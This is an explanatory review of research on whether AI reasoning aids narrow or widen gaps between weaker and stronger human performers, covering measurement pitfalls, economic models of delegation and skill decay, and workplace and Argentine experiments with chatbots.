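# Will AI reasoning aids widen or narrow gaps in human critical thinking skill?

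## What a gap in critical thinking is and how studies measure it

AI reasoning aids are AI systems, usually chatbots, that people use to analyse a problem, weigh evidence, form an argument or reach a decision. People differ widely in how well they do these things alone. Economists, psychologists and education researchers have been running experiments on whether the aids narrow or widen the gap between weaker and stronger performers, and the results conflict. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) recounts that AI raised the performance of weaker workers most in customer support, sales, professional writing and consulting. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business mentor, low performers did worse and high performers did better. The average effect was nil, so looking only at the average would have missed both changes.

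Some of this conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. The grade on a report written with a chatbot reflects the work of the person and the chatbot together. Profits depend partly on which advice an entrepreneur chose to follow. An exam taken without the chatbot shows what a student can do alone. The same aid could easily narrow the gap in report grades and widen the gap in exam marks.

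Much of the stronger evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in schooling, motivation and everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the AI. To learn who gains, researchers also need each participant's baseline skill, meaning how well they did before anyone received the AI. They can then compare the AI's effect on low and high scorers.

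### What critical thinking is, and whether it is one skill

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed well over a dozen definitions of critical thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* summarises them as "careful goal-directed thinking", which involves analysing claims, weighing evidence and alternatives, and checking one's own conclusions. *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020), in the teachers' magazine American Educator, adds that the thinking must be self-directed, so a person who merely carries out someone else's instructions is not thinking critically. On that view, a student who pastes in a chatbot's analysis has not thought critically, even if the analysis is flawless.

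Critical thinking depends on willingness as well as ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* reports that among almost 8,000 American students, scores on a test of critical thinking skill correlated only weakly with scores on a questionnaire about the disposition to use it. Two people equally able to spot a chatbot's mistake may therefore differ in whether they look for one.

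Researchers disagree about transfer, which is whether someone who learns to think well in one subject will think well in another. The philosopher John McPeck argued in 1981 that general thinking skills do not exist, because thinking is always about something. His critics replied that writing and speaking are always about something too, but schools teach them as general abilities, at least up to a point. They could also name skills that clearly apply across subjects, such as noticing when someone has confused a necessary condition with a sufficient one.

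The remaining question is factual, and the evidence leans towards the narrower view. In a classic experiment that American Educator describes, people tried to work out how to destroy a tumour with a ray that also harms healthy tissue. Some had just read a story about rebels attacking a fortress, which contained a perfect analogy to the solution, but they still could not solve the problem. Nearly everyone solved it once the experimenters mentioned that the story might help. The readers could use the idea, but it had not occurred to them that it applied. Expertise shows a similar pattern. Neurologists, for example, do not diagnose heart cases well.

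Halpern and Dunn (2021), in *Critical Thinking*, argue instead that skills such as judging a source's credibility do transfer if teachers teach them with transfer in mind. They cite an experiment with seven groups in which only the group that received critical thinking instruction improved its reasoning. But American Educator points out that evaluators in much of this research tend to test students on the same sort of task they practised. A more recent review, Yang's *Easier Said Than Taught*, concludes that teaching within a subject helps students with similar problems, but that transfer to unfamiliar ones is "elusive".

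A difference between two people on a business case should therefore not be taken as a difference in how well they think about vaccines or elections. Both camps agree that thinking critically about any topic takes knowledge of that topic. A chatbot can supply that knowledge on demand, so it may raise the scores of people who reason well but know little about the topic. Scores may then converge even though nobody's reasoning has improved.

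### Tests, essays and stand-ins

Some tests of critical thinking are multiple-choice, with a short passage followed by questions such as which assumption the argument rests on. They are easy to mark, but the listed options give the test-taker a cue, as Butler (2024) notes in *Predicting Everyday Critical Thinking*, a review of eight tests. Written tests avoid this cue but are harder to grade fairly. The best-known, the Ennis–Weir essay test, presents a letter calling for a ban on night-time roadside parking. Each of the letter's eight paragraphs contains a logical flaw, which the test-taker has to find and explain. Butler also found that only a few test developers had shown that their scores predict everyday behaviour. The Halpern assessment is one exception. People who scored higher on it reported fewer avoidable mishaps, from late-payment fees to arrests for drunk driving.

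Researchers usually express gaps on such tests in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If a test has an average of 60 and an SD of 10, someone who scores 70 is one SD above average and, if scores follow a bell curve, ahead of about 84% of test-takers. Using SDs lets researchers compare results from tests with different scales.

Whether researchers find a gap in critical thinking can depend on which test they use. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Jiang, Luo and Tian, 2026) compared 355 first-year students at a Chinese university with 33 older students who had competed in debates. The debaters scored 3.83 standard deviations higher on the Ennis–Weir essay test, an enormous margin, but the two groups scored about the same on a set of multiple-choice items. The exact margin deserves little weight because the debaters were few and further into their degrees.

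Most experiments with AI use none of these instruments. They measure how well people perform a task, such as answering a customer, writing a business memo or passing an economics exam, and treat performance as a stand-in for critical thinking. Such tasks require analysis and judgement, but they also reward fluent prose, speed and knowledge of the subject. If a chatbot mainly improves the prose, the marks will converge while the quality of analysis stays the same. Studies of education have a further weakness. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* notes that researchers mean widely different things by "learning outcomes", and that in one pool of 69 experiments with ChatGPT, the measures of higher-order thinking were students' self-reports.

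Coursework has become a particularly poor guide to what a student can do. Science and Technology Daily (2026), in *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"), reports that an education researcher at Tsinghua University found that an AI agent could complete every assignment in his online course and answer the questions.

### The assisted gap and the unassisted gap

The assisted gap is the difference in performance between stronger and weaker people when both have the AI, and the unassisted gap is the difference between them when neither has it. In an invented example of how the two gaps can diverge, two people take tests of equal difficulty, each marked out of 100, at three points in time.

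| | Weaker person | Stronger person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| With AI | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| Afterwards, without AI | 42 | 74 | 32 |

The gap between the two people starts at 30 without AI. It falls to 5 when both use the AI, so an employer who sees only their assisted work would have little reason to prefer one to the other. When they work without the AI again, the gap is 32, because both have learned something but the stronger person has learned slightly more. Whether the AI has narrowed or widened the gap depends on whether they will have it when their performance matters.

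Experiments also need a control group that never gets the AI, because people may improve between tests through practice alone. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve. More educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.548 SD without AI and by 0.139 SD with it. Among those who had been given AI, the gap was 0.200 SD on follow-up questions answered without it. Because the follow-up was a different and shorter test, the relevant comparison is with the control group's gap on the same questions, not with the 0.548 SD.

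People's scores with AI help are a poor guide to their ability without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later did worse on their own than their assisted scores had suggested. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with an AI assistant held about 27 of 64 discs at the end of a game, against fewer than 22 for players without one, but showed no reliable advantage in later rounds without the assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in randomised studies AI dependably improves assisted performance, while its effects on what people can do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive. It also notes that records of everyday chatbot use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while the experiments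 that do measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

### Four measurement problems

Researchers can choose the right gap and still misjudge how it changed, most simply because scores hit a ceiling. Suppose a quiz has 20 questions, and without AI one person gets 12 right and another gets 19. With AI, both get 20. The gap has fallen from 7 to 0, but the stronger person could gain only one point, and a harder quiz might have shown that person still well ahead. The invented scores of 85 and 90 in the table are close enough to 100 that a ceiling could be affecting them too. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether scores bunch at the top. Cruces and colleagues did so and found that scores with AI remained well spread out, so a ceiling does not explain the narrowing they reported.

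Regression to the mean can make a gap appear to narrow when nobody's skill has changed. If every student in a class has the same ability, worth 50 points, and luck on the day adds or subtracts 10, half the class might score 60 on a pretest and the other half 40. A researcher would label these halves "strong" and "weak". On the next test luck is random again, so both halves average 50, and the 20-point gap disappears without any AI. Real pretests measure skill as well as luck, so the gap shrinks only partly, but the bias is always toward convergence. A control group's gap shrinks for the same reason, so the researcher can subtract that shrinkage. A study that only compares people before and after they get the AI can't make this correction. Even with a control group, a noisy pretest labels some strong people "weak" and some weak people "strong", which blurs any true difference in how much the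 AI helps each group. To reduce this problem, researchers can average several pretests, or sort people by something other than a test score, as Cruces and colleagues did with schooling.

Studies must also choose whether to measure a gap as an absolute difference or as a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a weaker analyst finishes 2 reports a day and a stronger one 4, and that with AI they finish 3 and 5.5. The absolute gap grows from 2 reports to 2.5, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8. One researcher could report that the gap widened and another that it narrowed, without either making an arithmetic error. This problem is well known in medical statistics. Scientifically Sound's *Understanding interaction (subgroup) analysis in randomised studies* (2019) gives an example in which the rates to be compared are 3% and 1% among women and 4% and 2% among men. The difference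 is two percentage points for both sexes, but the ratio is 3 for women and 2 for men.

Measuring gaps in standard deviations (SDs) creates a similar ambiguity, because AI can change the spread of scores. If unaided scores have an SD of 20 points, the 5-point gap in the table is 0.25 SD. If scores with AI have an SD of only 5 points, the same gap is 1 SD. Researchers need to use the same SD for every comparison. Cruces and colleagues used the SD among less educated participants without AI.

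The hardest problem to fix is statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. To estimate the AI's average effect, a researcher compares the half of the sample with the AI to the half without it. To find out whether the AI helps weaker people more, the researcher has to estimate separate effects for weaker and stronger people, each from half as many participants, and subtract one from the other, which combines the errors in both. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With N participants, two equal groups and scores whose standard deviation is σ, the typical error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the difference between the two groups' effects. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference between effects takes four times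 as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, which Gelman thinks is a reasonable default, it takes sixteen times as many.

A trial with 400 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.28 SD. To have the same chance of detecting a 0.28 SD difference between the effects on weaker and stronger participants, it would need 1,600 people, and for a difference of 0.14 SD it would need 6,400. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues calculated in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (2004) that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size. For a difference half that size, Gelman puts the chance at 10%, and studies that do get a statistically significant result will overstate the true difference more than threefold on average.

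If the AI helps one group and does nothing for the other, a sample large enough to detect the average effect is also large enough to detect the difference between the two effects, because that difference is twice the average effect. Smaller differences require more people. By Gelman's formula, an experiment with a thousand people can reliably detect a difference between effects only if it is about 0.35 SD or more. A small trial that reports "no difference" between stronger and weaker participants is therefore usually inconclusive, and any dramatic difference found in a trial of that size is probably exaggerated.

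## Economic models of when AI narrows or widens gaps

Few experiments have enough participants to test every way AI might affect less and more skilled people differently, so economists have built models to suggest what to look for. They start from stated assumptions, for example that people know when the AI is better than they are, and work out mathematically what follows. These models can show the conditions under which a gap could narrow or widen, but not how large the effect is in real life. The numbers in the worked examples here are invented.

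Three recent models differ in what people still contribute once they have AI: doing the tasks it does badly, noticing what needs improving, or catching its mistakes.

### Handing over the tasks that AI does better

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An analyst, for instance, has to find the relevant facts and then judge what they imply. Each person has a separate skill level for each task, and so does the AI. People hand a task to the AI if it is better at it than they are, and otherwise do it themselves. The quality of the work on each task is therefore the higher of the person's level and the AI's.

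In the simplest version, a person's total is the sum of their skill levels. Suppose Ana has a level of 8 at finding facts and 4 at judging them, while Ben has 3 and 7. Without AI, Ana's total is 12 and Ben's is 10. If both get an AI with a level of 5 at finding facts, Ana gains nothing because her own level is higher, but Ben's total rises to 5 + 7 = 12, which equals hers. If the AI's level then rises to 8, Ana still gains nothing and Ben's total reaches 15. The gap falls from 2 to 0 and then rises to 3, with Ben ahead.

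With an AI at level 7, the totals would be 12 and 14. The gap would be 2, the same as at the start, and a researcher who looked only at its size would conclude that the AI had changed nothing. Benzell and Myers therefore recommend tracking individuals over time.

The outcome also depends on which task the AI does well. If the AI had a level of 7 at judging facts but could not find them, Ana would rise to 15 and Ben would stay at 10, so they would end up further apart even though the AI was equally capable.

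Ana and Ben are good at different things, but often one person is better at everything. In that case, the gap narrows at first, whichever task the AI does. Benzell and Myers show this for jobs in which skill at one task multiplies the value of skill at the other, as when good facts are worth little to someone who misjudges them. Their main formula for output is the square root of the product of the two skill levels. Suppose a stronger person has levels of 9 and 4, and a weaker person has levels of 4 and 1.

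| AI's level at the first task | Stronger person's output | Weaker person's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Until the AI passes level 9, only the weaker person uses it, so the gap shrinks. After that, both use it, and each improvement benefits the stronger person more because they are better at the task that remains. An experiment with one generation of AI could therefore find that the gap narrows, a repeat with the next generation could find that it widens, and both could be right. Benzell and Myers add that the gap widens more steeply in this later phase if people's skills were more unequal at the start.

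If the AI improves at both tasks, the gap can close. With an AI at level 8 on both tasks, Ana and Ben would each score 16. Benzell and Myers conclude that AI equalises fastest when it improves evenly across tasks. The two-task model leaves out tasks that AI cannot do, which remain a source of inequality.

Benzell and Myers list ten experiments and natural experiments with AI. The gap between workers narrowed in seven, including ones on coding, legal work and customer support, and widened in three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. *The Economist* had suggested that high performers gain more from AI when the work is complex. Benzell and Myers argue that the effect depends instead on how skills are correlated across people and how the AI's skill level compares with theirs. They suggest, more speculatively, that the gap usually narrowed because AI was better than the worst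 workers at cognitive tasks but not yet better than the best, and because people who are good at one cognitive task tend to be good at others. If so, gaps should start to widen as AI overtakes the best workers at some tasks but not others.

The second half of the explanation has reasonable support. Among 1,618 employed Americans, scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a university entrance test, had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was positive in every industry and occupation examined, but it can be negative within a single firm. If a firm hires people whose overall output is about the same, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at another. A selective university that admits students on their total marks could produce the same pattern. AI might then widen a gap among those students that it would narrow in the general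 population.

The weakest assumption is that people know when the AI is better than they are. If they always knew, nobody would do worse with AI than without it, but the low-performing Kenyan entrepreneurs did do worse. Benzell and Myers acknowledge this problem. If Ana wrongly trusted the level-5 AI to find facts, her total would fall from 12 to 9. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) drops the assumption and lets people differ in how reliably they check the AI's work. In that model, a more capable AI can make poor checkers do worse because they delegate more work to it than they should.

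A direct test of the model would measure each skill separately, along with the AI's level at each task. If the stronger people are better at every task and the AI's level is between theirs and the weaker people's, the model implies that the gap must narrow. An experiment that found the gap widening under those conditions would be strong evidence against the model.

### Noticing what to improve

Benzell and Myers fix the list of tasks in advance, but much reasoning is open-ended. Someone might draft an argument, notice a weak point, repair it and look for another. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this kind of work. It distinguishes implementation skill, which is how well a person carries out an improvement, from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgment is the ability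 to turn a result into the right action, as when a doctor knows which treatment a diagnosis calls for.

The basic version leaves out payoff judgment and has one main formula:

V = γM / (1 − γ)

V is the total value a person can expect to add to a piece of work. γ (gamma) is opportunity judgment, the probability that the person notices something to improve in a given round. M is the net benefit of each improvement, the value it adds minus the effort it takes. M depends on implementation skill and on the AI.

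At each step, the person has probability γ of noticing an opportunity, in which case they gain M and can expect a further V from the steps that follow. Otherwise they stop. So V = γ(M + V), which rearranges to the formula above. Someone with a γ of 0.8 makes 0.8/0.2 = 4 improvements on average, compared with 0.5/0.5 = 1 for someone with a γ of 0.5.

Suppose the stronger of two people has a γ of 0.8 and the weaker has 0.5. The AI raises M for both.

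| | M, stronger | M, weaker | V, stronger | V, weaker | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Modest AI | 3.2 | 3 | 12.8 | 3 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Powerful AI | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 4 |

The modest AI mostly makes up for poor implementation. It can rewrite a clumsy paragraph or run a calculation. This helps the weaker person far more, so the gap falls from 11 to 9.8. With the powerful AI, both people implement equally well, but the stronger person still finds four times as many improvements as the weaker person, so an extra unit of M is worth four times as much to the stronger person. The gap narrows only if the AI raises the weaker person's M by more than four times as much as the stronger person's.

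As with the two analysts' reports, the absolute gap and the ratio move in opposite directions. From the first row to the last, the gap grows from 11 to 18, while the ratio falls from 12 to 4. The gap matters to an employer filling a single job, who now loses 18 units of value by picking the weaker person, up from 11. The ratio matters if the employer could instead hire several weaker people to replace the stronger one, which now takes four people rather than twelve.

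In the fuller version, people differ in all three abilities and the AI's quality is θ (theta). To get exact results, Agrawal and colleagues choose formulas in which the AI adds θ/s to the benefit of each improvement, where s is implementation skill, so someone with half the skill gets twice the boost. They prove that inequality, measured by the variance of V, first falls and then rises as θ grows if differences in implementation skill are large enough relative to differences in opportunity judgment. If people differ only in opportunity judgment, inequality rises from the start.

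The later rise in inequality does not always come from differences in judgment. If everyone has the same judgment, the boost eventually carries less skilled people past more skilled ones, and inequality then grows as they pull further ahead. This reversal follows from the formula θ/s, and it seems odd to expect it from a real AI. The fall and rise in the table is more believable because it does not require this reversal.

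The effect of payoff judgment is harder to predict. An AI that diagnoses a disease more accurately helps a doctor who knows how to treat it much more than one who doesn't. But people put in less effort once they have the AI. If they cut back so far that their results get worse, the AI will be worth less to people with good payoff judgment.

Agrawal and colleagues use the model to explain why computers increased inequality while AI has mostly reduced it within workplaces. They suggest that AI may still be in its first phase, in which it replaces implementation skill. Their best evidence about the second phase comes from Toni Roldán-Monés's experiment at a university debating competition. AI helped the weaker debaters express their arguments more clearly, and it helped the stronger ones with refutation, credibility and the quality of their arguments. Clarity seems to be a matter of implementation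 and refutation a matter of judgment, but this is an interpretation, because the experiment did not measure the two abilities separately.

The model's most questionable assumption is that γ stays the same whether or not people have the AI. This suits design software better than a chatbot, because anyone can ask a chatbot what is wrong with an argument. If the powerful AI also raised the weaker person's γ from 0.5 to 0.7, that person's V would rise from 6 to 14, and the gap would be 10, slightly less than it was without AI. At a γ of 0.8 there would be no gap. So if an experiment found that chatbots helped poor noticers find as many worthwhile improvements as good noticers, that would count against the prediction that better AI eventually widens the gap. It would also count against the model if, among people with equal implementation skill, those who notice more gained no more from the AI.

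### Practising less and missing the AI's mistakes

Both of these models treat people's skills as fixed, so they concern the assisted gap. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, let skills grow with practice and fade without it, which brings in the unassisted gap. In their model the quality of a piece of work depends on a single input:

x = e + h(s, a)

Here e is effort, s is skill and a is the amount of help the AI gives. The function h describes how skill and AI help combine. In the simplest case, h(s, a) = s + a, and a unit of AI help replaces a unit of effort. Effort has a constant cost per unit. People choose the effort that leaves them best off on the current task, without considering what they might learn from it.

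Suppose it is worth bringing the sum of a person's skill, their effort and the AI's contribution up to 1 and no higher. Without AI, someone with a skill of 0.2 puts in 0.8 of effort, and someone with a skill of 0.6 puts in 0.4. With a reliable AI that contributes 0.3, their efforts drop to 0.5 and 0.1. People move up skill levels faster when they put in more effort, and they slip back at a constant rate through forgetting. Aouad and colleagues prove that a more helpful AI shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards. If skills fade fast enough, even the work people produce with the AI can get worse as the AI improves.

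With a reliable AI, less skilled people still practise at least as much as more skilled people, which keeps the population in a single cluster. The population can split if the AI sometimes fails and people differ in how well they can tell. Suppose the AI does the whole task 80% of the time and contributes nothing the other 20%. Perfect work is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs 0.5. A person with a skill of 0.2 cannot tell when the AI has failed. Their effort would be wasted on the four tasks in five that the AI completes, so a unit of effort adds 0.2 on average but costs 0.5, and they stop trying. A person with a skill of 0.6 always spots the failures and puts 0.4 units of effort into each, an average of 0.08 per task.

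| | Effort without AI | Effort with AI | Output without AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled person | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| More skilled person | 0.4 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |

With the AI, both people practise less than before. The less skilled person used to practise twice as much as the other and had a chance of catching up, but now only the more skilled person practises.

Over time, this reversal can split a population into separate groups. In a model with three skill levels, people at the bottom cannot spot failures, so they put in no effort and few of them move up. People in the middle can spot failures, and they practise enough to move up faster than they forget. If people at the bottom move up at half the rate at which people forget, and people in the middle at twice that rate, the population settles at 40% at the bottom, 20% in the middle and 40% at the top. Individuals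 still move between levels, but they do not stay in the middle for long.

Aouad and colleagues prove that no such split can occur if everyone is equally good at checking the AI's work. When people improve at checking as they become more skilled, the main route to a split has two requirements. First, the AI must be reliable enough that someone who cannot check it is better off not trying. Second, people must become good enough at checking to act on their doubts before they become so skilled that the task takes no effort. An AI that fails more than half the time can also cause a split, but the requirements are stricter. Even when the requirements hold, a split appears only for some rates of forgetting and some sets of skill levels.

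The less often an AI fails, the more accurate a person checking its work has to be. Suppose the AI gets 80 tasks out of 100 right, and the person's checks are also right 80% of the time. The person will correctly flag 16 of the 20 failures and wrongly flag 16 of the 80 successes, so only half of the flags are right. If the burden of effort is half as large as its possible gain, anyone less accurate than this does best to ignore their own doubts. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the checks have to be 95% accurate for half of the flags to be right. A more reliable AI can therefore leave fewer people with a reason to keep practising, although it also makes fewer mistakes for them to catch.

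In Agrawal and colleagues' model, inequality changes because the AI improves, whereas here the population can diverge even if the AI stays the same.

The model assumes that skill comes only from effort and that AI help only reduces effort, so it cannot represent a chatbot that explains its reasoning and leaves people better informed. Aouad and colleagues cite a trial in which programmers who learned a new coding library with AI later scored lower on a test. That result supports the assumption about effort, but it does not show that a population splits. Studies would undermine the prediction of a split if they found that people's accuracy at spotting the AI's errors has little to do with their skill, or that weaker people keep working as hard as stronger people when they have the AI.

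*Cognitive Debt* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its main model, AI multiplies people's existing ability, so the most able people use it most and lose the most unaided skill. This can narrow or even reverse the gap in unaided skill. If AI instead helps less able people more, they lose skill faster. Much of the disagreement is about who gives up more practice, which researchers can observe.

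### AI that assists and AI that works alone

The models above describe individuals doing a given job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models a whole economy, in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people. It examines how wages change when AI arrives and firms reorganise around it.

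An AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them solve problems that would otherwise require an expert and doesn't compete with them for routine work. If the AI can work alone, the largest benefits go to the most knowledgeable people, who can leave routine work to it and handle the exceptions themselves. Restricting AI to giving advice would therefore reduce inequality, but it would also reduce total output somewhat.

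Who gains and who loses also depends on how much knowledge the AI has. If it works alone and has only a routine worker's knowledge, the least knowledgeable people can lose, because they compete with it and get help from less expert colleagues than before. If it has as much knowledge as the experts, the least knowledgeable gain from cheap advice, and people whose knowledge matches the AI's lose. An AI that could solve every problem would make even the most knowledgeable people worse off.

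These predictions depend on people changing roles and on wages adjusting across the economy, so an experiment inside one firm cannot test them. But Ide and Talamàs point out that the studies in which AI narrowed gaps mostly tested it as an assistant. Those results may not apply to AI agents that do whole pieces of work on their own.

### Predictions that experiments can test

The models of individual work make different predictions about what happens when researchers change one feature of an experiment, such as how many times people may revise their work. In the example based on Agrawal and colleagues, the powerful AI produced a gap of 18 because the stronger person kept finding things to improve. If each person could make at most one improvement, their expected values would be 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, a gap of only 1.8. Benzell and Myers's model does not include the number of revisions.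 They would expect a wider gap when the AI has overtaken the stronger person at one task and a valuable task remains for people to do.

Researchers can also take the AI away and test everyone again. If skills are fixed, as in the first two models, the unassisted gap should be the same as in a control group that never had the AI. The gap can be wider under the assumptions of Aouad and colleagues, because poor checkers stopped practising. It should be narrower under the main assumptions of *Cognitive Debt*, because the strongest people relied on the AI most. The test is more informative if researchers also record how much of the work participants did themselves, since the last two predictions depend on practice.

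A third option is to tell participants whenever the AI has failed, which would make everyone equally good at spotting its errors. In the example with the unreliable AI, the less skilled person would start putting in 0.8 units of effort on each failed task, or 0.16 on average across all tasks. That is twice as much as the more skilled person, and the gap in output would disappear. If weaker participants in a real experiment knew about the failures and still did nothing, their inability to check could not be the explanation.

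## Work experiments in which AI output can be handed in

The first large experiments with generative AI used ordinary office work, such as answering customers and writing press releases. Participants could usually hand in the AI's text with or without editing it. Weaker participants gained most in nearly every experiment, and the claim that AI narrows skill gaps comes largely from these results.

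### Early results from older models

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The assistant proposed replies during a chat, and the agent could send, change or ignore them. The company gave agents the assistant at different times (a staggered rollout), so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents still waiting. This comparison is weaker than random assignment because it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate.

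The assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. In their review of these early studies, Cruces and colleagues report a gain of roughly 30–34% for novice or less skilled agents and little effect for the most experienced. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* adds that the most experienced agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. A small part of the convergence therefore came from this drop in quality.

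Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at outages, when the software stopped making suggestions. Agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had used it for longer and followed its suggestions closely. This suggests they had learned something, but it may have been good answers to one company's recurring problems, which would be useful to the company without improving the agents' thinking in general.

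Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomised experiment with 444 college-educated professionals. Everyone did a first writing task unaided, and half could use the early-2023 version of ChatGPT for a second. According to Cruces and colleagues, ChatGPT raised quality by about 0.45 SD and cut the time taken by about 0.83 SD. People who had scored lower on the first task gained more.

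*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of them with GPT-4. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Quality rose by about 43% among those who started in the bottom half and by 17% among those in the top half. Gains of that size would have closed a 22% gap between the two halves. But the percentages compare consultants with their own earlier scores, so regression to the mean probably explains some of the difference between the halves' gains.

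The consultants' experiment also included a business case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. The spreadsheet figures pointed to a different answer than a careful reading of the interview notes did. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Both tasks called for analysis and writing and looked like normal consulting work, so participants had no obvious way to tell in advance which one the AI would do badly.

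*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines three field experiments involving 4,867 software developers. An AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Developers in that study decided for themselves whether and how to use AI, so its results depend on those decisions as well as on what the AI can do.

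All these AI models are far weaker than those available in late 2026. GPT-3 and GPT-4 could produce competent text, but it was often worse than a good professional's. In Benzell and Myers's model, gaps narrow under those conditions.

### An education gap in Argentina

The early experiments are also limited because people who work for the same firm tend to be alike, as the firm often chose them for the skills that the experiment measures. Cruces and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies in Argentina and comparing people with different amounts of schooling. The less educated group (520 people) had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further qualification. The more educated group (654 people) had completed more than half of one, and most had finished it.

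Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. The attached report contained text, a table and a figure. Participants had to write back with a diagnosis and a solution, using only the information supplied. The task took about 10 minutes on average, and participants could earn up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards for good answers. Half the participants, chosen at random, got a chat window with GPT-4.1, already loaded with the report, and a short tutorial on how to use it.

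Content counted for two thirds of the score and writing for one third. Right afterwards, everyone answered a few follow-up questions about the same problem without AI. The table shows scores in standard deviations above or below the average for less educated people who never had the AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score, no AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score, with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
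| Found the root cause, no AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause, with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Follow-up score, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up score, had AI earlier | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The AI closed about three quarters of the gap in task scores between more and less educated people. Less educated people with AI also scored well above more educated people without it. The remaining gap of 0.14 SD is not statistically significant, and the true gap could be zero or as large as about 0.3 SD.

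The gap in content fell from 0.53 to 0.14 SD, about as much as the gap in writing, which fell from 0.50 to 0.12 SD. Better prose therefore does not account for the result. The analysis that people handed in also became more similar in quality, although the AI may have done much of it.

Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers and might have favoured AI-written text. To check this, two economics students marked a random tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9. About 13% of the people who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it anyway, and 16% of those offered the assistant never used it. Both would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually using AI.

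### What remained when the AI was gone

In the follow-up, participants had to state the root cause, as if the boss had not yet read their email, and then answer two multiple-choice questions, one about the figure and one about a fact from the task. Less educated people who had used the AI scored 0.17 SD higher on average than those who had not. The gain for more educated people was 0.07 SD, which could be due to chance.

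AI's effect on the unassisted gap is much less clear. The gap was 0.20 SD among people who had been given the AI and 0.30 SD among those who had not, but a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.40). The data are compatible with anything from the gap disappearing to it growing by 0.13 SD. The sample of 1,174 people was large enough to establish that AI narrowed the assisted gap. But to have an 80% chance of being detected, a change in the unassisted gap would have had to be about 0.33 SD, which is more than the entire gap in the control group.

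All of the improvement came from the open question about the root cause, and many participants had just watched the AI answer that question. On the multiple-choice questions, participants who had the AI scored slightly, but not significantly, lower than those who never had it. Participants could have produced this pattern simply by remembering the AI's diagnosis. Cruces and colleagues are careful to describe the gains as carrying over, because nobody had to solve a new problem.

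The researchers then divided the people offered the AI into four groups, based on whether they asked it for help with more or fewer parts of the task than the median participant, and whether they spent more or less time on the task. They treat time as a sign of effort.

| | Task score | Follow-up score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Much AI help, more time | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Much AI help, less time | 1.97 | 0.07 |
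| Little AI help, more time | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Little AI help, less time | 0.55 | −0.15 |

Heavy users of the AI did equally well on the task whether or not they hurried, but minutes later those who had spent longer on it were ahead by two thirds of a standard deviation.

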